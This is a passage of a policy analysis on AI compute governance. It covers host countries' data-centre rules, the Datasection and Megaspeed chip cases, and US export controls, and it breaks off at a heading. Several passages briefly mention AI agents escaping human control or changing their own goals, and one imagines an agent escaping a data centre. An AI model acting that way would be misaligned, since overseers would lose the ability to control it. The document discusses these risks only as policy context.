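Japan's energy-saving law could help with a register. It requires reports from companies that use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year. A data centre drawing about 0.7 MW around the clock would reach that amount, so the law covers sites far smaller than those satellites can reliably find. As in Europe, the reports would not distinguish servers with AI chips from other servers.

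Inspections may be easier for Japan to accept than its light AI law suggests. Japan has long admitted international inspectors to its civil nuclear sites, including the plant at Rokkasho that is meant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, so it is used to letting foreign officials into places with valuable technology. But it agreed to those inspections under a treaty that most countries have joined, and no such treaty exists for compute.

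### Chinese use of chips near Osaka

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was renting Nvidia B200 chips in the Osaka area, according to Benzinga (2025). US rules barred Nvidia from selling those chips to China. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI data centres.

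The cluster was about the same size as the hypothetical one in the Osaka example. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s for the site, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of the same report. Those chips have about as much computing power as 11,000 H100s and could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in under a month. None of the reports establishes what Tencent used them for.

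The evidence that Tencent was the customer is good but not conclusive. The Financial Times and Barron's both relied on unnamed sources. When Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

The company's accounts support part of the story. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that almost all of Datasection's AI revenue in the year to March 2026, ¥30.5 billion, came through one Tokyo intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection described the customer behind it only as one of the world's largest cloud companies, which fits Tencent but also several American companies.

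Datasection then lost an order worth ¥80 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Datasection cut its annual sales forecast from ¥162.2 billion to ¥17.3 billion, citing the cancelled order and delays at its data centres, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *データセクション、売上高予想を1622億円から173億円に下げ 最終赤字15億円へ* (2026). The customer was probably the unnamed cloud company, because in May Datasection had expected ¥79.9 billion from continuing that relationship.

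The United States announced its new rule on remote access at almost the same time, and *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, linked the two events. The customer may have expected the rule, but it is doubtful that the announcement itself caused the loss, because Datasection published its new forecast on the day the rule appeared. The forecast is also less than four months' sales at the rate the business had reached in October 2025. This could mean that the work stopped well before November, though a change in accounting could produce a similar figure.

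#### Whether the rentals were legal

The rentals appear to have been legal under US rules as companies understood them at the time. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, called the arrangement "legal but geopolitically fraught". The US Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

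In May 2025 the Commerce Department had warned companies that training AI models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible links to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning was a reason to check the customer carefully, not a general ban. Datasection maintained that the department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips.

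The department now argues that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) disputes this, because the 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China and did not expressly mention rented compute. The dispute matters to every host country because a promise of secure chip supplies is harder to believe if following American advice does not protect an operator from a later American claim.

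The position under Japanese law is less clear. ServerNews reports that Datasection took steps to stay outside certain Japanese laws, including the foreign exchange law, which suggests the company saw some risk. Selling through a Tokyo intermediary may have helped, since both parties to the contract would then be residents of Japan. But according to the same summary, the intermediary's purpose was to protect data.

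### What the US rule changes for Japanese operators

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a US licence when a data centre provides a Chinese company with computing power above a threshold that VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates to about 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips. The Osaka cluster has about 15 times as many. The rule also covers several other countries under US arms embargoes.

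Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives Japanese operators until 17 February 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips already in Japan can also need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them for a Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

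Selling through an intermediary no longer avoids the problem. Chip suppliers must keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, and a data centre that cannot provide enough information is a red flag. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to identify their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Datasection would have to find out which company is using the chips through NauNau Japan.

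Japan is still in a better position than some of its neighbours. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Thailand but not Japan, because of the risk that the chips will go on to China. The requirement could cause trouble for Datasection's planned cluster of 5,000 chips in Bangkok.

The United States has in effect introduced part of the second host duty in Japan without a Japanese law. The US rule is meant to deny access to certain customers, so operators must find out who the customer is, but not how large the training run is or whether the model is safe. A compute scheme could build on the customer records, but Japan would have to add the questions about safety.

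### Japan's interests

Japan relies on the United States for its defence and for most of its AI chips. It has also signed Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative that the Dutch hesitated to join. Japan would therefore harm its own interests by openly refusing to enforce an American chip rule, and it seems to have little to gain from protecting a few companies that rent chips to Chinese customers.

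Japan also has some bargaining power. Companies such as Tokyo Electron make equipment that chip factories need, and Japanese firms dominate the market for some of the chemicals those factories use. So although Japan has a small share of AI compute, it could, like the Netherlands, make a scheme much weaker by staying out.

Japan's trade with China gives it a reason not to restrict Chinese customers. China has recently bought around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's output by value, and Japanese industry needs Chinese rare earths, which China held back during a territorial dispute in 2010. After the November 2026 rule, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries and promised "necessary measures", VOA reports. China could also target Japan if Japan passed a law against Chinese customers.

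Japan also wants more compute at home. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, planned to turn an old television-panel factory in Osaka into a 150 MW data centre for AI that it was developing with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports*. At 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the site could hold about 150,000. A scheme would be unpopular if it delayed such projects, but a guarantee of chips for them would be attractive.

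### Whether Japan would follow the United States

Japan seems likely to join a scheme with American support. It accepted limits on its equipment makers in 2023, even though China was an important market for them. Japanese operators already have to meet US demands for customer checks, so a Japanese law requiring similar checks would add little work. The AI Promotion Act commits the government to help write international norms and to base its guidelines on them. Joining early would give Japan more influence over the rules than waiting for Washington to apply them through Nvidia.

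The opposite case is that Japan would support the scheme but keep its own part voluntary. It considered stronger AI regulation and decided against it, and its best-known diplomatic success on AI imposes no binding duties. The equipment controls show that Japan will restrict exports to China under American pressure, but they are much weaker evidence that it would limit training by Japanese companies, or by American companies in Japan, for safety reasons.

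The second case is more convincing for now, because the United States has no general duty to report large training runs. Japan would have little reason to impose one on SoftBank while its American competitors had none. If the United States adopted one, Japan would probably follow within a few years, first through guidelines and the Hiroshima questionnaire and then, if companies failed to cooperate, by law.

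Japan could introduce customer checks sooner, since the American rule already makes them necessary for many operators. It might allow inspections at the largest sites if the United States and Europe also admit inspectors. A power to halt training would be the hardest to obtain, but Japan might accept it in a treaty that also bound the United States, if Japanese officials gave the order in Japan.

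## The Gulf, Southeast Asia, other hosts and China

Most hosts outside Europe and Japan want more AI chips and have few rules on how customers use them. South Korea is the main exception and has had a training-compute threshold in force since January 2026. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare the chips they import, largely because the United States suspects that some of those chips end up in China. China regulates AI services closely, but a threat to withhold chips would have limited effect because China already cannot buy the best ones.

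### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf governments want to host AI on a very large scale. The UAE can build quickly and is planning the 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, in May 2025 to build data centres and sell computing power and models.

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general AI law that binds developers, but both could impose a compute rule quickly because the same people run the state and the companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the company behind the Abu Dhabi campus. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. If either man agreed to report training runs, operators and parliament would be unlikely to stop him.

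But central control makes a host's reports harder to trust. An Emirati official who found an undeclared cluster at G42 would have to report a company chaired by one of the most powerful men in the country. Other members of a scheme would therefore probably want foreign inspectors in the Gulf earlier than in, say, Canada.

The UAE has accepted something similar for nuclear power. In 2009 it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement that gave it access to American nuclear technology, and it agreed to the stricter form of international inspections. Saudi Arabia spent years resisting the same terms. This is only mildly encouraging for a compute scheme with the UAE, because the UAE gave up facilities it did not have, whereas a compute cap would restrict a business it is spending billions to build.

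Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would let foreign governments apply their own law inside certain data centres in the country. Japan, for example, could license training runs at a Japanese hub near Riyadh. But a country outside the compute scheme could also get a hub, and Saudi inspectors might then have no right to enter it. If Saudi Arabia joined the scheme, its duties as a host would have to override its hub agreements.

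After Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026, a Gulf government may be reluctant to share a list of its sites and chips, because the list could help an enemy choose targets. Satellites can find the largest campuses anyway, so secrecy would mostly protect smaller sites and details such as power connections. An attack would also make the register harder to verify, because inspectors would have to establish whether missing chips had been destroyed or moved.

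Both countries need American permission to carry out their plans. Chips for the UAE need a US licence unless only preapproved organisations take part in the deal, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Gulf governments would probably accept registration, customer checks and even inspections in return for a reliable supply of chips. They would find a cap harder to accept because they are building for the largest training runs.

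### Megaspeed and the chips in Southeast Asia

Malaysia and Singapore have had trouble keeping track of the chips that pass through them. The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. According to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. At about $31,000 each, that sum would buy nearly 150,000 H100s, though some of it presumably went on other equipment.

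US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, five related companies and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba on its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with them and will usually not get one. The Alibaba subsidiary had lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, which pledged its entire business as security. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips and says it will fight the listing.

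The department says it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The listing does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed says it complies with US export law, and investigations in the United States and Singapore are still open.

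Even the location of chips can be hard to establish. A senior Indonesian official said police had searched Megaspeed's office in Indonesia at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and found server racks but no GPUs. The police confirmed the request but denied searching the office, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026).

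Malaysia changed its position on the case within a fortnight. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and could not see which law would apply if the company used its GPUs in its own data centres. The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether servers had left the country illegally. After the American listing, it had data centres instructed not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

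Singapore has been firmer about fraud than about American export rules. In February 2025 its government said it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using their links to Singapore to evade them. That month prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia, alleging that they had misled the suppliers about who would use the servers. This is an offence under Singapore law, regardless of American law.

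Singapore is short of land and electricity, and largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Much of the demand went across the border to Johor in Malaysia. Singapore's AI rules are mostly voluntary, but the country has capable regulators and depends on its reputation as a place to do business. It would probably accept customer checks and chip reporting if other financial and trading centres did the same.

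### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Johari announced the disclosure plan on the same day as his remarks about Speedmatrix. Data centres would have to declare who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). If the bill passes with the disclosure duties, Malaysia could have a legal register of AI chips before the EU or Japan.

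Operators would have to declare only GPUs under US export control, so the register would closely reflect American concerns. That scope makes sense for a rule meant to stop smuggling, but a safety rule would also have to count Chinese chips, which could become common enough to matter. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using Huawei's AI chips, then withdrew the statement.

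Electricity figures will not make up for missing chip data. *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, from Tom's Hardware, says that Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000. A site with 7 MW of power for its chips alone could therefore run 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The B200s would have roughly 50 per cent more computing power but could use the same amount of electricity. Cooling and idle time make it even harder to estimate computing power from electricity use. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers or whether officials would visit the sites.

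Customer checks will take longer. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers when the US rule took effect on 19 November. Operators had not previously had to provide them, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Some data centres only rent out space and power for other companies' servers, so they may have little idea who uses the chips. Malaysia could require these data centres to collect the information from their tenants, though Chinese and American customers may both object.

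#### What Malaysia has to lose

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about RM60 billion ($15 billion), but China invested about RM38 billion, and Malaysia would like to keep both as investors.

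Malaysia has approved 117 data centres, of which 55 are operating. The approved centres could draw up to 23,500 MW, more than the 22,500 MW that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* reports the ministry's forecast that data centres will make up 11 per cent of demand in 2027, or roughly 2,500 MW. Most of the approved capacity is therefore unlikely to be in use soon. Still, 2,500 MW is a lot for a compute scheme to leave out, even if only a small part of it powers AI chips.

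The new licence requirement is already affecting Malaysia. Nvidia reportedly told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop sending AI servers there, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Operators complained that the US government had not explained how to apply for a licence. Hosts that want to comply need workable instructions as much as a promise of supply.

US companies are exempt from the US chip curbs if they meet reporting requirements. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts expect them to take a larger share of the market, which would make it easier for Washington to regulate Malaysian sites through their operators. But The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres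 abroad. If he imposed the tax, Malaysia could lose American investors in addition to any Chinese customers lost because of the chip curbs.

Malaysia would probably accept registration and customer checks, since it is already moving towards both. It would find it harder to accept a cap that drove away its largest investors, and it has given no sign that it wants to judge whether AI models are safe.

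### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The United States named these three countries, along with Malaysia and Singapore, as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Indonesia's first reply was cautious. Its communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called the country nonaligned and a friend of the United States, and said its use of AI chips broke no international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026).

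Ten days later Meutya set out three measures, according to *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). Ministries would agree on a common position, the government would strengthen oversight of data centres, and Indonesia would ask Washington to ensure that companies following the rules could still get chips. She also urged operators to find out who their customers are and what those customers use the computing power for.

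Asking customers about their work goes further than asking for their name and nationality. An operator that knows a customer is training a large model could report the run under a safety rule. For now, operators are only encouraged to ask, with no threshold or penalty, and Indonesia's broader AI rules are still developing. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry sent the State Secretariat two draft presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap. Their broad principles are meant to accompany efforts to attract investment.

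The responses of the Thai and Brazilian governments are less clear. Both want data centres, and TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, has planned large ones in each country. The US rule on remote access exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. That exemption may cover TikTok's video feed, but it probably would not cover a chatbot that ByteDance trained at the same site.

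Thailand published principles for an AI law in 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024, although the lower house still had to approve it. Neither text would require data centres to report their chips. Brazil may be harder to pressure than the Southeast Asian hosts. When the United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian exports in 2025, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil went ahead with the trial.

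All three might agree to identify large customers in return for clear and predictable licences. If a scheme sets a high training limit, their other duties could probably come later, because few of their sites are likely to be large enough to reach it yet.

### South Korea's training-compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree that implements it sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a covered system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The Osaka run would pass the EU's threshold, but it would have to continue for nine or ten months to reach South Korea's.

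The penalties are also much lighter than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about the cost of renting 10,000 H100s for one hour at $2 per chip. The government also promised at least a year without fines.

South Korea's law, like the EU's, regulates developers and providers of AI but contains little about companies that rent out chips. A foreign developer could therefore probably train a model in South Korea for customers elsewhere without having to report it.

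South Korea wants to be one of the world's leading AI powers, and in October 2025 Nvidia promised its government and companies more than 260,000 chips. The country also has bargaining power, because SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory that AI chips need. It could fairly easily agree to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would be harder to accept, because it would hold South Korean companies well below what the leading American developers have already reached.

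### India and Canada

India and Canada both want more computing capacity, and both have turned away from a general AI law. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws and advised against a separate one for now. In February 2026 its government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. India would be somewhat reluctant to license the business it is trying to attract.

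India has also objected for decades to treaties that give a few countries special rights. It never signed the NPT, which it considers discriminatory. A compute scheme in which only the United States and China had vetoes would revive that complaint.

India accepted nuclear inspections on terms it had negotiated. Under an arrangement completed in 2008, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, which opened its civilian reactors to international inspectors but kept its military ones closed. A similar bargain on compute might cover commercial data centres, leave out military sites and guarantee chip supplies. Exempting military sites would be risky, though, because a large AI cluster can switch from commercial to military work without a change of hardware.

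Canada came closer to binding rules. A bill introduced in 2022 would have imposed duties on developers of high-impact AI systems, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economy. Canada has promised C$2 billion for AI computing.

Canada would be an easier partner than India despite these setbacks. It has an AI safety institute, belongs to the G7 and already works closely with American regulators. If the United States required reports of large training runs, Canada would have little reason not to follow. Canada would find it harder to act first, because a developer could move to a US site across the border.

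### China

China is the second-largest host, and the United States already denies it the best chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy, with a licence, is the H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A further threat to withhold chips would therefore have little effect on official sales.

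The United States could still reduce China's supply of smuggled chips and its use of chips rented abroad. Better enforcement could do Chinese companies a lot of harm. But it would give China's government no obvious reason to join a safety scheme, unless joining restored some of the access to chips that China had lost.

China requires companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment. These rules mainly cover content and have no training-compute threshold. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in international AI rules. A central UN role would give China and developing countries more influence than a group of chip suppliers would.

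Several Chinese advisers oppose a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most and that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, compared AI to aviation, supporting safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. They were not speaking for the government, but their comments suggest that incident reporting would be easier to agree on than a cap.

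China can also put pressure on other hosts. The US government has warned that some new Chinese regulations could let authorities seize the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls (Sky News Arabia, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, 2026). China says the regulations do not target any particular country. A Malaysian operator with business in China might still hesitate to cut off a Chinese customer on American orders.

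#### The US-China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two countries would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue had already taken place during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

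The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen earlier that month. According to Bessent, they agreed there that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. They were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He did not mention data-centre inspections or limits on training. Even for the incident channel, both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree which ones to share, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

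Such reports could be a first step towards a compute scheme. If an AI agent escaped from a data centre, each government would want to know where the chips were, who was using them and whether the operator had shut them down. Officials who had shared that information after an incident might later agree to share some of it before one occurs. But the dialogue is tied to trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt it.

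### Likely compute havens

Ranking these hosts requires judgement because much of their capacity is only planned. The table starts with the host that has the most capacity at stake. "Distance" means how far a host's law and stated policy are from the five host duties.

| Host | Capacity at stake | Dependence on US chips | Distance from binding compute rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Very large | Lowest, but still significant | Far: binding AI rules, but no compute threshold |
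| UAE | Very large if the campus opens | High | Far in law, though the government could act fast |
| India | Large, mostly planned | High | Far: prefers existing laws |
| Saudi Arabia | Large, mostly planned | High | Far in law, though the government could act fast |
| Malaysia | Large | High | Moderate: disclosure law planned |
| South Korea | Moderate, with large plans | High, but makes essential memory | Nearest: threshold in force |
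| Canada | Moderate | High | Moderate: no AI law, but close to US policy |
| Singapore | Moderate, with little room to grow | High | Moderate: voluntary AI rules, strong enforcement |
| Brazil | Small, with large plans | High | Moderate: AI bill passed by the Senate |
| Indonesia | Small | High | Moderate: customer checks encouraged |
| Thailand | Small | High | Far: AI law at an early stage |

China is the large host most likely to stay outside a scheme led by the United States and its allies. It would be unattractive to foreign developers trying to avoid the rules, because its own companies are short of chips and a foreign developer might not trust a Chinese operator with its model. The greater danger is that Chinese developers would continue large training runs at home.

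The UAE and Saudi Arabia could attract more foreign customers. Their own populations and companies need only a small part of the planned capacity, so the two countries have to sell the rest abroad. They are unlikely to defy Washington while they need American chips, but they could become havens from compute rules if the United States stayed outside a scheme or quietly allowed its own companies to train there.

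Malaysia is the host most likely to become a haven by accident, because it has many operators and does not yet know who all their customers are. Its response to the Megaspeed listing suggests that it would act against a named company, so other governments could probably do more by helping it build a complete register and train inspectors than by threatening it. However, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

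## How the United States controls chips sent to other countries

The US government can regulate an AI chip in another country without that country's consent, because American export law applies to the chip wherever it goes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers this law. In January 2025, BIS limited how many chips most countries could buy, but it never enforced the limits. Since November 2026, it has mainly restricted who can rent the chips. Neither approach required a host country to adopt AI safety rules.

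### How US law follows a chip from Taiwan to Osaka

In the Osaka example, Nvidia designs the 10,000 H100s in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the finished chips can reach Japan without entering the United States. US law can still apply at every stage, starting with how BIS classifies the chip.

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and servers containing them under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The rate is doubled because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

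An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls start. The TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip does twice as many operations at half the bit length.

A chip's classification matters only if the chip is subject to US law, which for a chip made in Taiwan depends on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States controls a product made abroad if it was made directly with certain US technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was. The rule covers nearly every advanced chip, because TSMC and its rivals use American machines and chip designers use American software. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei.

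The foreign direct product rule for AI chips originally applied only to certain destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, and BIS kept that worldwide reach when it scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip also stays under US control after it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review. For example, H100s would remain under US control if a Japanese company assembled its own servers around them.

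Many shipments of controlled chips need no licence. BIS requires one if the destination is on a list, if the buyer has its headquarters in a restricted country, or if the chips are for a restricted use. About 45 countries are now on the list for advanced AI chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Japan is not one of them, so Nvidia can usually send H100s to Osaka without a licence.

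Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, which includes China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For example, a supplier would need a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary in Osaka.

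BIS can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions that bind the buyer after delivery. Its published policies indicate the likely answer for each destination, from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling chips like the H200 to China, including checks on the buyer's customers, limits on remote access and third-party testing.

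US controls still apply after the chips are delivered. If the Osaka operator sold its chips to a company in Bangkok, US law would treat the sale as a re-export, and the operator would need American permission even if no American took part. A change of user or use within Japan, called an "in-country transfer", can also require permission. In November 2026, BIS applied the in-country transfer rule to renting out computing power, which made it much more important for data centres.

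### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to make it easier for trusted foreign data centres to buy chips. Under a programme that began in October 2024, it could approve a data centre once, and suppliers could then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. The host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), which was a more direct promise than host governments had to make under the other measures discussed here.

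The AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), followed in January 2025. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, including foreign-made ones, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes. It then relaxed that requirement for some countries:

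- Companies in 18 favoured places could buy chips without a licence if they met certification requirements. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists them, and they include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members.
- Most other countries had a national allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes got no such allocation.

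An allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover five sites like the one in Osaka. The finished Abu Dhabi campus would need 400 times that allocation, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents. The rules restricted small buyers less, because each customer could get up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Large projects in capped countries depended on operators that BIS had approved in advance. An operator from a favoured country could apply for "universal" approval, which let it build in many countries, while "national" approval covered a single country. A universally approved operator could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, according to a copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile. An operator with a million H100-equivalents, for example, could put at most 250,000 in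 countries such as Malaysia, India and the UAE combined. It also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one.

Approved operators also had to meet security standards for ownership, personnel, the supply chain and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary standard for cloud services that the US government buys (BIS 2025). These standards would have made chips and models harder to steal, but would not have made the models less dangerous.

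The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that training produces, for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. It used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as South Korea's. Here too, BIS wanted to control who got the model. Developers could train models of any size without safety tests, provided the weights stayed where US law allowed.

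The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the purpose of the controls as keeping the world's AI on "American rails" and putting "security and trust standards" in place abroad. Governments could double their chip allocation by signing an arrangement that aligned their export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with American policy. The policy changes did not include rules on training runs.

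#### Why the United States withdrew it

The country groups left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the 18 favoured countries, so EU leaders saw the rule as a threat to the single market. American companies also objected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that the rule "could advantage the very rivals" it was meant to hold back, and another trade group urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it, according to Export Compliance Daily. A third group complained that BIS had not followed the normal rulemaking procedure.

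The warning that the caps would drive customers to rival suppliers was reasonable but somewhat premature. A country that could not buy enough Nvidia chips would have looked for another supplier, but Huawei had far too little capacity to replace Nvidia worldwide. The caps were more likely to drive customers away in the 2030s than in 2025.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS had presented the caps as a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability, but dropped them within four months.

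The replacement took 18 months, and the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations throughout. Because the rule had restated some older restrictions, companies weren't sure which of them still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to clarify that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, as they had since 2023. Host countries that had planned around the caps, or around their removal, had good reason to doubt the next American rule.

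### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026, news organisations reported that US officials had drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip purchases worldwide. The draft would have restored the broadest feature of the Diffusion Rule. The US government could then have set conditions for every host country, including Japan and Germany, when approving sales.

The draft did not take effect in that form. Before the November 2026 rule, suppliers still needed licences for only about 40 destinations, according to Legal 500. The November rule formally removed the worldwide requirement and replaced it with narrower ones. This was the second time US officials had considered requiring every foreign buyer to seek permission and then chosen more limited rules.

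### The rule of November 2026

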